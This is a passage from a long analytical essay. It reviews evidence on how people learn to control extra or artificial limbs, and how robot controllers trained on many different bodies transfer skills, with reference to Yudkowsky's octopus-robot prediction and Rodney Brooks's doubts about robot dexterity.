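In *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024) tested the Thumb on 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96. Only four could not wear or control it. The others had up to a minute to get used to it and then 60 seconds to move objects into a basket. Some picked up pegs with the Thumb alone, and others picked up foam shapes with the Thumb and their fingers together. About 98% succeeded, taking a median of four seconds per object. Ten of the 13 people who failed never used the Thumb in the task,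 possibly because they misunderstood the instructions.

This shows that almost anyone can start using a simple new actuator right away if someone explains it. The test was easy, though, and most people could move a peg much faster with their own fingers. Children aged 11 and under did worse than older children, and teenagers did worse than young adults. Clode and colleagues suggest that attention may explain the teenagers' results, since teenagers already control their own bodies well.

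Kieliba, Clode and colleagues studied longer practice in *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (2021). They analysed 20 people who trained with the Thumb for five days and 11 controls who wore a version that didn't move. Those with a working Thumb had it switched on for about three hours a day and moved it for just under half of that time, or roughly seven hours over the five days.

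The participants improved at every training task and got better at touching the Thumb to each fingertip, even blindfolded. On the first and last days, they built a tower of wooden blocks while doing simple sums aloud, and the sums did not measurably affect their building. They seem to have learned to use the Thumb without giving it their full attention.

The controls did the same one-handed tasks with only their own five fingers. After five days, the Thumb helped only with tasks in which it held one object while the fingers did something else, such as stirring a cup. The controls did better on all the other tasks.

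Training may also have affected the natural hand. In brain scans taken without the Thumb, the activity patterns for the five natural fingers had become less distinct from each other. This change seemed to have at least partly faded in 12 people scanned again 7 to 10 days later. It is unclear how much of the change the Thumb caused, because the difference between the trained group and the controls was not statistically significant.

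### What people learn when they learn the thumb

A person might learn to use the Thumb by memorising which toe presses each task needs, or by learning more generally how it responds. To find out which, Molina-Sanchez and colleagues trained people for seven days and then tested them under new conditions. The skill carried over to new tasks and postures, and even to wearing the Thumb or its controller on a different part of the body.

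This is good evidence that human motor learning can resemble Beth's. Such learning would help a person whose robot arm had new controls, because they wouldn't have to start from nothing. But the Thumb has only two degrees of freedom, so there is much less to map than in an octopus's arm.

The training also made the Thumb less mentally demanding to use, though it slightly worsened people's balance. Even so, people who carried their skill over to new conditions were no more inclined to use the Thumb when they had a choice. *Motor Learning Outside the Body*, the preprint of the same study, reports that participants still preferred their own hand.

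Experience with the natural hand may not help much either. Shafti, Haar and colleagues (2021), in *Playing the piano with a robotic third thumb*, built a similar device and found that one pianist could improvise with 11 fingers within an hour. They then asked six pianists and six beginners to play a short sequence ten times, using a foot-controlled version of the thumb for notes beyond the right hand's reach. Both groups improved for about five attempts and then levelled off. The pianists did better than the beginners when they played the distant notes with their left index finger, but not when they used the robotic thumb.

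The pianists' skill did not seem to extend to a finger they moved with a foot. With only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. Ten attempts are also too few to show how good either group could eventually become.

Results from a robotic hand that shares control with its user suggest that people can keep improving for much longer. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), four people with between half an hour and more than 30 hours of experience competed to finish a task quickly. Their first attempts averaged 173 seconds, compared with about 234 seconds for novices on their third try. The system's developer, who had the most practice, finished in 52 seconds. The competitors swapped tips and the developer was not a typical user, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from practice.

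People can also control a new limb with their breathing. In a Swiss project, about 20 people moved a robot arm forward by breathing out and back by breathing in. After practising with blocks, they handled other objects faster and more precisely than people who hadn't practised, according to SNSF's *What if we had a third arm?*. But they had trouble applying the skill while typing with their natural hands, a serious limitation for a third arm meant to work alongside the other two. The lead researcher, Silvestro Micera, expects control by breathing to remain rudimentary.

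### People born with six fingers

People born with extra fingers can show what a brain does with an additional limb from the beginning of life, which training adults for a week cannot. In *Augmented manipulation ability in humans with six-fingered hands* (2019), Mehring, Akselrod and colleagues studied a 17-year-old and his 52-year-old mother, both born with a fully developed extra finger between the thumb and index finger of each hand. Scans of the son showed that the extra finger had its own muscles and nerves, and that moving it produced a distinct pattern of activity in his sensorimotor cortex.

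Both six-fingered people could move the extra finger independently and pinch it against any of the others. The researchers classed each finger at each moment as resting, bending or straightening, which allows 3⁵ = 243 combinations for five fingers and 3⁶ = 729 for six. The two people used a wider variety of combinations than any five-fingered hand could, and they moved their fingers just as quickly as other people do.

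In a video game, people with six fingers on one hand had to press six keys as boxes on a screen reached a target at increasing speeds. Over five days, they did as well with all six fingers of that hand as with five of them and one finger of the other hand.

These cases count against a strict version of the match explanation, in which evolution prepares the human brain for exactly five fingers. Working sixth fingers are rare, so natural selection is unlikely to have shaped the brain specifically to control them. A weaker version still fits these cases, because the brain and the finger developed together, and the finger came with suitable muscles and nerves. An adult who straps on a robotic thumb has neither advantage. Two members of one family also can't show how useful extra fingers usually are, since many extra fingers are not fully developed.

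### Painting with the feet

*Organized Toe Maps in Extreme Foot Users* (Dempsey-Jones, Wesselink and colleagues, 2019) describes two professional artists who were born without arms and paint with their feet. They used their feet for 80% and 76% of the everyday tasks on a standard questionnaire, and had used about nine-tenths of the tools on another list. Each artist used one foot to handle objects and the other to hold things steady.

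Touching the toes of the artists' more skilful feet activated brain areas arranged in the same order as the toes, much like the usual map of the fingers. The control participants had no such map. *Hand before foot?* similarly reports that most people have a separate area for the big toe but overlapping areas for the smaller ones. Monkeys have individual toe maps, so Dempsey-Jones and colleagues suggest that humans may inherit the capacity to form them but need enough practice with their feet to do so.

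The artists could also feel finer spatial detail with their toes than other people. Surprisingly, they were no better at moving one toe while keeping the others still. They evidently write, draw and eat with cutlery by coordinating the toes with the rest of the foot, without needing a foot that moves like a hand. Capuchins similarly use tools despite their awkward thumbs.

The artists had practised since childhood and are two of only three such foot artists in the UK, so their skill is closer to the upper limit than to what an average person would achieve. A foot is also less foreign than it may seem, because it has five digits, the brain already has connections to its muscles, and human ancestors used their feet to grasp branches.

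### Altered bodies in virtual reality

Researchers can use virtual reality to study changes to the body without building physical limbs. In *Homuncular Flexibility in Virtual Reality* (2015), Andrea Stevenson Won, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues gave some people a third virtual arm that extended from the chest. These people controlled the arm by rotating their wrists, and with practice they hit more targets than people with two virtual arms. Much of this advantage came from the third arm's reach, because people with two arms had to step forward to touch the furthest targets. In another experiment, the researchers exaggerated the movements of people's virtual legs, and people began to use their legs more when this helped with the task.

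Both experiments used transfer, since the participants moved their real wrists and legs. They show that people can quickly adapt to a new relation between a movement and its result, but a virtual arm has no weight and cannot drop a heavy object.

The review *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* reports that people can also come to feel that they own and control virtual extra limbs. Someone can feel that a limb is theirs even if it moves clumsily, so this feeling isn't evidence of skill. *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title as the robotic hand study, notes that thorough user evaluations of extra robotic limbs are still scarce and that most studies only test whether a concept works.

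### Brain-machine interfaces in paralysed people

People who cannot move their arms can still use brain-machine interfaces, usually by imagining or attempting a familiar movement while a decoder translates the resulting brain activity. In doing so, they reuse an old command, even though it no longer reaches the muscles.

In the well-known experiments, the person who controlled the most degrees of freedom was a woman with paralysis in Pittsburgh. Jennifer Collinger, Andrew Schwartz and colleagues reported in 2013 that she could move a robot arm freely in three dimensions on the second day of training. After 13 weeks she controlled seven degrees of freedom: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for its grip. She completed about 92% of the test movements. In 2015 the group replaced the single grip command with four commands for the shape of the hand, which brought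 the total to ten.

Ten degrees of freedom is a lot compared with the four commands that macaques used to feed themselves with a robot arm. But the woman's robot arm resembled a human one, and she could imagine reaching with her own. A different body might be harder to control, even with fewer degrees of freedom. In one encouraging example, Matthew Willsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that a paralysed man had flown a virtual drone with four degrees of freedom by trying to move his fingers. Although a drone is nothing like a hand, he could control it using finger movements he already knew.

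Control is also hard to maintain over time, because the brain activity for the same imagined movement changes slightly from day to day. UCSF (2025) describes an interface that uses an AI model to follow these changes. A man whom a stroke had left unable to move or speak used it to control a robot arm for seven months, whereas earlier devices of this kind had worked for only a day or two. Karunesh Ganguly, who led the work, calls this a blend of human and AI learning. The blend is useful for patients, but it makes the person's own learning harder to measure than the monkeys' learning in Ganguly's experiments with a fixed decoder.

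Some people learn to control a cursor with a brain implant very quickly. The first British patient with a Neuralink implant began moving a cursor the day after surgery in October 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports the company's claim that several of its 21 participants have beaten the 8 to 10 bits per second usual for an able-bodied person with a mouse. This measure combines speed and accuracy in choosing targets. One participant passed 10 bits per second within a week.

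These are the company's own figures. When 12 people had implants, Health Exec's *Neuralink users reveal power to move robotic arms* noted that the trial's results had not been fully disclosed. For typing, there is independent evidence from a March 2026 study, reported by Smithsonian Magazine, in which two paralysed people used a virtual keyboard, one of them typing as fast as an able-bodied person texts on a phone. But controlling a cursor takes only two degrees of freedom and a way to click, so it is much easier to match the performance of a mouse than that of a hand.

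Adding one more option can make control considerably worse. In *Adaptive Neural Reorganization Enables Real-Time Finger-Level Robotic Control in BCI-Naïve Stroke Survivors* (2026), nine people moved the fingers of a robotic hand by imagining finger movements. By the end of training, the system identified the intended finger 83.5% of the time with two choices and 61.4% with three. Correcting for lucky guesses, as with the ape and toddler tests, lowers these scores to about 67% and 42%.

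Lack of touch also makes a robot arm harder to control. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher, Robert Gaunt and colleagues added artificial touch to a paralysed man's robot arm by stimulating the part of his brain that processes touch from the hand. His median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. He could see the arm throughout, so sight had been a poor substitute for feeling when the fingers made contact.

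Natural touch can help people control a device even when it comes from a body part that never touches the objects being handled. In *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control and learning*, researchers used anaesthetic to numb people's big toes, which control the Third Thumb, while they learned to use it. They found that sensation from the toes supported both control and learning. Using an existing body part to control a device therefore provides some feedback along with the command, which a brain implant doesn't do unless engineers add it.

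### Why people give up prosthetic arms

People who wear prosthetic arms have more practice with artificial limbs than almost any laboratory volunteer, yet many stop using them. Elaine Biddiss and Tom Chau (2007) reviewed 25 years of surveys and found average rejection rates among adults of 26% for arms powered by body movement and 23% for electric ones. Among children, the rates were 45% and 35%.

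A common type of electric prosthetic hand reads the activity of two muscles in the remaining part of the arm, one to open the hand and the other to close it. This uses existing muscle commands, but far fewer than a natural hand does. Tasks that were once automatic become a series of deliberate steps. The wearer may have to send a special signal to switch modes before changing grip, and has to watch the fingers because most prosthetic hands provide little or no sense of touch.

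Weight is another problem. *Sensory- and Action-Oriented Embodiment of Neurally-Interfaced Robotic Hand Prostheses* puts one participant's natural hand at about 450 grams, compared with 507 for a commercial robotic hand and 640 for a research model. The commercial hand is only 13% heavier, but a prosthesis usually hangs from a socket that presses on the skin, while bones and muscles support a natural hand.

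Many people who reject an artificial arm still have a natural hand and find that hand easier to use for most things, so high rejection rates don't show that people can't learn to use artificial arms. But the rates are a useful corrective to impressive demonstrations, because a person can learn to control a device and still reasonably decide that it isn't worth the effort.

### Robots at a distance

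Teleoperation systems usually make learning easier by copying the operator's own movements. *Open-TeleVision* (Thomason, 2024) describes a system in which the operator wears a virtual reality headset and a humanoid robot mirrors the movements of their head, arms and hands. Software converts the operator's poses into robot poses, so the operator hardly has to learn to control a new body. The robot's camera turns with the operator's head, and the system updates 60 times a second. A researcher at MIT used it to operate a robot in San Diego, about 3,000 miles away.

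Little HERMES, a pair of robot legs about a third the size of an adult's, uses its operator's reflexes to balance. IEEE Spectrum's *This MIT Robot Wants to Use Your Reflexes to Walk and Balance* describes a suit that pushes on the operator when the robot's movement differs from theirs. If the robot starts to fall, the operator feels it and reacts, and the robot copies the reaction. The robot could step, jump and walk a short distance, but it needed a supporting frame. The engineers also had to scale human walking to the robot's proportions, because short legs fall faster than long ones.

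This approach makes good use of the match between a human brain and body, but it depends on the robot's body being similar enough to the operator's. For example, an operator has no reflex for regaining balance on eight flexible arms.

Even with a fairly simple robot, teleoperation can be slow. In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), Cheng Chi, Shuran Song and colleagues compared ways of recording a person arranging a cup. An expert using a hand-held gripper worked about half as fast as with a bare hand, but more than three times as fast as when operating a robot arm with a desktop controller. This makes teleoperation less than about a sixth as fast as the bare hand. A system that mirrors the operator's arm movements would probably be quicker, but it would still have some delay and often give the operator no sense of touch. Thomason also lists operator fatigue as an unsolved problem.

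The hand-held gripper had no sensitive fingertips either, so much of the slowness must come from working through the robot and its controls, not only from losing the fingers.

How long people take to become competent depends on the standard. Someone can make a robot copy an arm movement almost immediately, but working quickly for a whole shift without dropping things is a different skill. Times with the robotic hand ranged from nearly four minutes for novices to under one for the developer, which suggests that a first session is a poor guide to what an experienced operator can do.

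### Could a chimpanzee do as well?

A chimpanzee could probably learn to use some of these devices. Rats, pigs and goldfish can operate simple controls, and macaques can use brain-machine interfaces. A chimpanzee might find the Third Thumb's controls easier in one respect than a person would, because its feet can grasp.

Humans do seem to get started faster than other animals. Visitors to the exhibition used the Thumb within a couple of minutes because someone told them what to do, whereas an animal would have to work that out from rewards. This is a benefit of language, but it doesn't show that the human brain learns faster once both species understand the task.

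For a fair test, researchers could give chimpanzees and children a worn or table-mounted gripper with a foot controller designed for each species. Neither group would get verbal instructions, and both would first learn to move objects by hand. The researchers would then count how many attempts each group needed to do the same task with the gripper, and add degrees of freedom until one group could no longer do it.

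A second test could move the controller from the foot to another part of the body, as Molina-Sanchez and colleagues did. If people then kept much more of their skill than chimpanzees, they would have learned a more general model of the device. The human experiments had no matched ape groups, so they can't show whether this kind of learning is distinctively human.

The brain-machine results don't provide a controlled comparison between humans and macaques. The woman in Pittsburgh controlled more degrees of freedom than the macaques that used the feeding arm, but she also had different electrodes and a different decoder, and she could follow instructions. The electrodes and decoder may explain as much of the difference in control as her brain does.

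### How far this supports the octopus-robot prediction

Whether people could learn to steer Yudkowsky's octopus-like robot depends on how much of the control the console automates. If each of the eight arms has three flexible sections, and each section can bend in two directions, the robot has 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 degrees of freedom, without counting changes in length. A console could reduce the operator's commands to 24, three per arm, by letting the operator position only the tip of each arm while software calculates the bends.

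| What the operator controls | Commands at once | Closest human evidence | Likelihood of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tip of one arm at a time | 3 | Robot arms with seven to ten degrees of freedom | Very high |
| The tips of two arms at a time | 6 | Humanoid robots that mirror two human arms | High |
| The tips of all eight arms | 24 | None this complex | Doubtful |
| Every bend in all eight arms | 48 | None this complex | Low |

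The likelihoods are judgements, not measurements. They refer to gaining useful control of the robot after a reasonable amount of training. Using it as well as an octopus uses its body would be much harder.

The results support a modest version of Yudkowsky's prediction. People readily learn to use familiar movements to produce new effects, and they can keep improving over many hours of practice. Someone who moved one or two of the robot's arms at a time could probably make it walk slowly across the sea floor and pick things up. The prediction did not require speed, and slow control would be enough for many jobs.

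The results give much less support to the idea that a human brain could control the octopus's body itself. The people who did best either grew up with the extra finger or the skilful foot, or used a device that engineers had fitted to movements they already knew. In a closer test, an adult would spend months controlling several flexible arms through a fixed decoder, using brain signals unrelated to any familiar movement. If they kept improving as researchers added more arms, the human motor system would look much more general than experiments with thumbs and cursors can show.

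## Robot controllers trained on many bodies

Researchers have trained robot controllers on many different bodies, much as Yudkowsky imagined for MotorCortex Zero. These controllers help fill gaps in the brain-by-body table because one network can control several robots, and a person and a network can take turns controlling the same robot.

### Putting different robots in a common form

A network takes in one list of numbers and produces another. One robot may have a single camera and seven motors, while another has four cameras and twenty motors. Before one network can control both, engineers need a common format for what the robots sense and do.

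For robot arms, the simplest solution is to command the hand instead of the joints. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration between 21 institutions, did this with seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for how far the gripper opens. Each robot's software turns these into joint movements, as the software did for the robot arm that macaques used to feed themselves. The researchers picked one camera view for each set of recordings and resized the images to a common size.

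The same seven numbers can still produce different movements on different robots, because the researchers rescaled each set of commands to a common range. If one arm moves sideways at up to 10 centimetres per second and another at up to 50, a half-strength command moves the first at 5 and the second at 25. The numbers also set positions on some robots and speeds on others. The network had to learn what its commands would do from only the camera images and a written instruction.

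This approach makes transfer easier by hiding most of the body from the network. The network only chooses where the hand should go, so it never learns to coordinate the arm's joints, and seven numbers are too few to also control a second arm or a leg.

A walking robot needs commands for every joint. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) handles this by giving the network a description of each joint, including its range of movement and the properties of its motor. If dⱼ is the description of joint j and oⱼ is its current reading, a simplified version is

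summary = w(d₁) × f(o₁) + w(d₂) × f(o₂) + … + w(dₙ) × f(oₙ)

commandⱼ = g(dⱼ, oⱼ, summary)

The first line combines the readings from all the joints into a summary of the whole body, weighting each reading according to its joint's description. The second line computes the command for one joint from its description, its reading and the summary. Training adjusts w, f and g, which are the same for every joint, so the network can control a robot with 12 joints or 18 without changing its structure.

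Engineers supply the network with descriptions of its body from the robot's design file, so it doesn't have to learn what body it has. A human brain in an octopus's body would have to learn this without such a file.

### Mixing recordings from different arms

Open X-Embodiment pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded movements by 22 kinds of robot. Its experiments used data from nine robot arms to train a small network, RT-1-X, with 35 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and a large one, RT-2-X, with 55 billion. The large network had already learned from text and images on the web, and it then trained on roughly equal amounts of web and robot data.

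Laboratories with little data of their own gained the most. In five such cases, RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots, and it beat those methods in four of the five. But training on more bodies can also reduce performance. On Google's robot, which already had plenty of data, a small network trained on that robot alone succeeded 92% of the time. The same kind of network trained on all nine arms succeeded 73% of the time, while the large network reached 91%.

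To test transfer directly, the researchers had Google's robot attempt skills that appeared only in recordings of another arm, the WidowX. The large network succeeded 27.3% of the time when trained without data from other robots and 75.8% of the time when trained with it. Leaving out the main WidowX dataset lowered the success rate to 42.8%, so that dataset accounts for 33 of the 48.5 points gained, or about two-thirds. But leaving it out removed the recordings of the skills along with those of the arm, so the result doesn't show how much the similarity of the two arms mattered.

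General capacity and knowledge mattered too. A network with 5 billion parameters scored only 14.5% on the same test, but giving it a short history of images instead of just the latest one raised this to 44.4%. Two other networks of the same size differed only in whether they were trained on web data before robot data. The one with web training scored 48.7%, and the one without it scored 0%.

These results loosely resemble Cantlon and Piantadosi's claim that humans differ from other primates in how much information their brains can store and combine. More capacity and a longer memory both helped the networks use one robot's experience to control another. But nobody knows how to convert parameters into anything measurable in a brain, so the resemblance is only a weak test of the claim. The project also never tested its networks on a robot missing from the training data.

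### A thousand generated bodies

The locomotion study did test new bodies. The researchers used a program to generate 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The robots differed in the lengths of their parts, the number of knees in each leg and how far their joints could turn. The researchers trained on 817 of them and kept the rest, about a fifth, for testing.

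Each robot first got its own controller, which learned to walk by trial and error in simulation. A single network then learned to imitate all of these controllers. Each controller supplied 600 time steps of walking from each of 4,096 simulations, or about 2.5 million examples, for a total of about 2 billion across the 817 robots.

The more bodies the network trained on, the better it controlled walking in bodies it had not trained on. When it trained on about 40 robots (5% of the total), its average reward on the test robots was 18. With all 817, it was nearly 30. The reward measures how well the robot walks as commanded, with penalties for things like jittery movement, and is not a percentage. Adding more data from the same few bodies helped less than adding bodies. With only 5% of the bodies, performance almost stopped improving once the researchers had quadrupled the data for each robot.

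For robots with four or six legs, training on about 100 bodies of the same class gave most of the benefit. Humanoids kept improving with more bodies, probably because they fall over more easily.

The researchers then used the network to run two real robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a Unitree H1 humanoid, with no further training. Neither robot was in the training set, although robots with a similar arrangement of joints were. The Go2 walked steadily on grass, gravel and cobblestones. When the researchers restricted one of its rear knees, it settled into a stable limp. The H1 also walked, but less well.

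These results support a modest version of MotorCortex Zero. Training on many bodies produced a controller that worked immediately in new bodies of the same general kind. However, the task was only to walk on flat ground at a given speed, and the generated robots within each class had the same type of motor and the same weight distribution.

The specialists' short training time may matter as much as the transfer. Training all of them took about five days on 160 graphics processors, or less than one day per body on a single processor. If engineers can simulate a robot well, they may not need transfer to get it walking, because a controller can learn to move that body from scratch within a day. Tasks with soft or slippery objects are much harder to simulate, so robots that handle objects depend more on real-world recordings.

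### Working out a new body while using it

A controller that relies on a design file performs poorly when the file is wrong, for instance because a motor has worn out. Some locomotion controllers avoid this problem by using recent experience to infer how the body behaves.

Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that Ashish Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, trains a four-legged robot in simulation, where information such as how slippery the ground is and how much weight the robot carries is available. One network learns to walk using this information. A second learns to estimate the effects of these conditions from the robot's last few movements, so that the real robot can walk without being given the information. If a command that usually swings a leg by 10 degrees swings it by only 5, the controller can infer that the leg is weak or heavily loaded and send a stronger command on the next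 step. It adjusts in a fraction of a second, without changing the networks.

In *LocoFormer* (2025), Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal extended this idea to the shape of the body. They trained a network on many different generated robots with legs or wheels, and gave it a memory long enough to include earlier falls. It could control unfamiliar robots without an exact description of their joints, and cope with added weight or a failed motor. In hard cases, the robot fell at first and did better on later attempts.

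LocoFormer is closer to MotorCortex Zero than the thousand-body network is, because it has to infer what body it has. It also resembles Beth, who learned the map of the town instead of memorising routes. But it learned to adapt by training on bodies with rigid parts and a modest number of joints, which gives no particular reason to expect that it could adapt to eight boneless arms.

### Skills learned on another robot

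Walking robots all have roughly the same task, but a robot that handles objects must learn thousands, so engineers want each robot to learn from the others' recordings. The first model in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), had a large network in the cloud and a smaller one on the robot's computer to produce the movements. It could control different robots, but the versions for some of them could do little beyond the tasks they had trained on.

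*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a successor that controlled three robots with the same network: ALOHA (a pair of arms), a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid. During training, a method called Motion Transfer lines up the movements of different bodies so that the network can learn what they have in common. ALOHA and the Franka arms could then each do tasks that had been recorded only on the other, and Apollo could do some that had been recorded only on ALOHA. Networks trained on a single robot did poorly on the same tasks.

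Each robot's gain depended on how much data it already had. ALOHA had plenty, so adding recordings of other robots helped it less, but Motion Transfer made those recordings more useful. Apollo had little data and benefited most from the other robots' recordings, but Motion Transfer added less. The team thinks this may be because a humanoid differs too much from the other two robots.

All three robots in these tests were in the training data, so only the tasks were new. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, comes closer to a test with a new body. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, it can adapt to a new two-armed robot after a few hours of training. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) quotes Google's broader claim that the system adapts to "entirely new robotic bodies" in a few hours, but that phrase suggests a much bigger change than a new pair of arms.

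The company's own success rates also vary widely between tasks. Using the same type of five-fingered hand, Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in, and 40% of attempts to seal a ziplock bag, so the hand's shape alone can't explain the differences. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread first, and misalignment is hard to see with a camera.

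### Household tasks and videos of people

Benjie Holson, a roboticist, proposed a "Robot Olympics" of 15 everyday tasks in five categories, each with a bronze, silver and gold level. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt to do them by training its existing model, π0.6, further on each task. For most tasks, the extra training used less than nine hours of new data.

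On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and made 72% of the progress a task required. They reached gold level in three categories by going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The tasks were a fairly good test because someone outside the company chose them, although the company made a few changes. For example, the robot took the key from a table instead of a person's hand.

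Physical Intelligence also gave the same extra training to a standard model that had been trained on images and text but not on robot data. It never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. Together with the Open X-Embodiment result for networks without web training, this suggests that a robot controller needs both web training and earlier robot training. A model that can recognize a key still has to learn how to turn one, and practice with other objects seems to make that much quicker.

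Recordings of robots are expensive, so the company has also tried using videos of people. In work published in December 2025, its researchers treated a person as one more kind of robot, with hands in place of grippers. Adding the videos nearly doubled the robot's performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. But the videos helped little unless the model had first trained on a wide enough variety of robots, places and tasks.

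A human hand differs from a two-fingered gripper more than one robot arm differs from another, so robots learning from videos of people is some of the better evidence for a general ability. Still, the robots mostly learned where things should go, for jobs like tidying and sorting. Video shows where a person puts an object, such as an egg, but not how hard they grip it.

### The same robot with a person in control

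Comparing a person and a network controlling the same robot comes closest to the logic of the brain-by-body table, because only the controller changes. If an operator can do a job with the robot and the network can't, the robot's body isn't the cause of the failure.

The household tasks allow a rough version of this comparison, though the sample is small. Physical Intelligence usually trains its models on recordings of people operating its robots, so people could presumably do the tasks it attempted. The failures in the other 48% of attempts would then come mostly from the controller. The company missed two gold tasks because of the robot's body. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool, so no controller could have done either task with that body.

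In *RL-100* (2025), Kun Lei, Huazhe Xu and colleagues compared the speed of people and trained controllers more directly. They trained robots to copy human operators, then improved the controllers through trial and error. The robots did seven tasks, including pouring, folding cloth and juicing an orange, and succeeded in all 900 test attempts. The controllers were about as fast as people operating the same robots, or faster.

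A network can therefore match a person's final skill at running a particular robot, at least on a task it has practised. A network trained only to copy the operator would find it hard to do better than the operator, since the recordings include the operator's hesitations. Training by trial and error removes that limit. Physical Intelligence has used such training elsewhere to make its robots faster and more reliable, but not for the household tasks, so the 52% on those tasks is probably well below what its methods could achieve.

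But matching an operator is a low standard. In the cup experiment described earlier, a person operating a robot arm worked at less than about a sixth of their bare-handed speed. A trained controller sends commands straight to the robot, while a person has to use a console, so the comparison may underestimate what a human brain could do with a better connection.

People also still take on new tasks much faster than these controllers do. An operator who knows how to run a robot can try almost any household task after hearing one sentence about it. Physical Intelligence needed hours of data for each of its tasks, and RL-100 trained its controllers for one task at a time.

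### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built robots including Roomba vacuum cleaners and factory arms, thinks these methods will not produce human dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that within decades humanoids will do manual work as well as people and at lower cost. He particularly criticizes companies that hope to train robots mainly on videos of people.

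He starts with the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers first put the data into a form that reflects how people sense or communicate. Speech systems, for example, usually split sound into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of work on telephones. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. If dexterity depends on touch, networks are learning from data that leaves out much of what they need.

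There is good evidence that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Similarly, the paralysed man's robot arm became twice as fast when researchers added artificial touch.

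But the woman did light the match, so the video is better evidence that touch makes people fast and sure than that the task is impossible without it. A robot without touch might still do worse than she did, because she could feel with the rest of her hand and had spent a lifetime learning with normal fingertips. The first step of Brooks's argument is also weaker than he suggests, because image networks have since done well with much less built-in structure than the ones he describes.

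Physical Intelligence took on the tasks that Brooks had held up as a challenge, though without answering him by name. Its model works from images, instructions and the positions of the robot's joints, without a separate sense of touch. Spreading peanut butter and turning a key both need controlled force, and the robot could do both at least some of the time. Brooks had also endorsed Holson's guess that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres, but errors that large would keep a key from going into a lock.

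Physical Intelligence's broader reply is that robots don't have enough data. It argues that Moravec's paradox arises because the web is full of text and pictures but contains very little about how to move, and that robots should be able to learn any skill for which there is enough suitable data. Brooks could accept most of this, since the company compares learning to act without physical data to learning to see without images, and his complaint is that recordings without touch lack such physical data.

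Google DeepMind has reported greater reliability in newer results. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, ran Apollo humanoids on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car needed, with a success rate of 96%. In the laboratory, the new model succeeded 30 to 100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task, and worked 20 to 30% faster. All these figures come from the company, and no outsider has checked them.

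If the 96% is the chance of placing each part correctly, and nobody corrects the mistakes, the robot will fill a tray of ten parts correctly only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). It is far closer to being useful if the 96% is the chance of completing a whole tray. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, Kanishka Rao of DeepMind expects the last 4% to be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many kinds of task.

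That trade-off supports part of Brooks's case. He complains that robot hands can look good at one task without generalising beyond it, and Apollo reached the factory after several weeks of additional training. He also predicts that humanoids with even minimal dexterity won't be used profitably for more than ten years. A pilot that works on real production lines makes that prediction look too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that the robots earn more than they cost.

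Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In July it had said that it was still working towards this and that its robots needed to move faster. The version released that month had scores, such as 36% for screwing in a bulb, that were far below what an adult can do. A model that runs in the cloud also has some delay, which matters if a hand has to tighten its grip before an object slips.

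Brooks was wrong if he meant that robots could do little delicate work without touch data. He may still be right that without it they can't match people's speed and reliability across a wide range of manual tasks. The most useful evidence would come from training the same hand on the same recordings, with and without touch-sensor readings. If the difference in performance disappeared as the amount of data grew, cameras would be making up for the lack of touch.

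### Similar bodies or general learning?

The main results compare as follows.

| Source | Training | What was new in the test | Without transfer | With transfer | New data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open X-Embodiment* | 9 robot arms | Skills recorded on another arm | 27.3% success | 75.8% success | None |
| *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* | 817 simulated robots | 195 simulated robots and 2 real ones | Reward of 18, with 5% of the training bodies | Reward of nearly 30 | None, but a description of each joint |
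| *Gemini Robotics 1.5* | 3 robots | Tasks recorded on another robot | Poor | Much better | None |
| Physical Intelligence | Many earlier robot tasks | Household tasks | 0% success | 52% success | Under 9 hours for most tasks |

Most of this transfer seems to come from training on similar bodies. The clearest evidence is a test in the locomotion study, in which networks trained on only one class of robot were tested on all three. The best network trained on all three classes received two to five times as much reward as these networks did. About a third of the test robots belonged to the class each single-class network had trained on, so it may have learned almost nothing useful for the other two. The main network's representations of the robots formed separate clusters for humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots, and what it had learned carried over mostly within each cluster.

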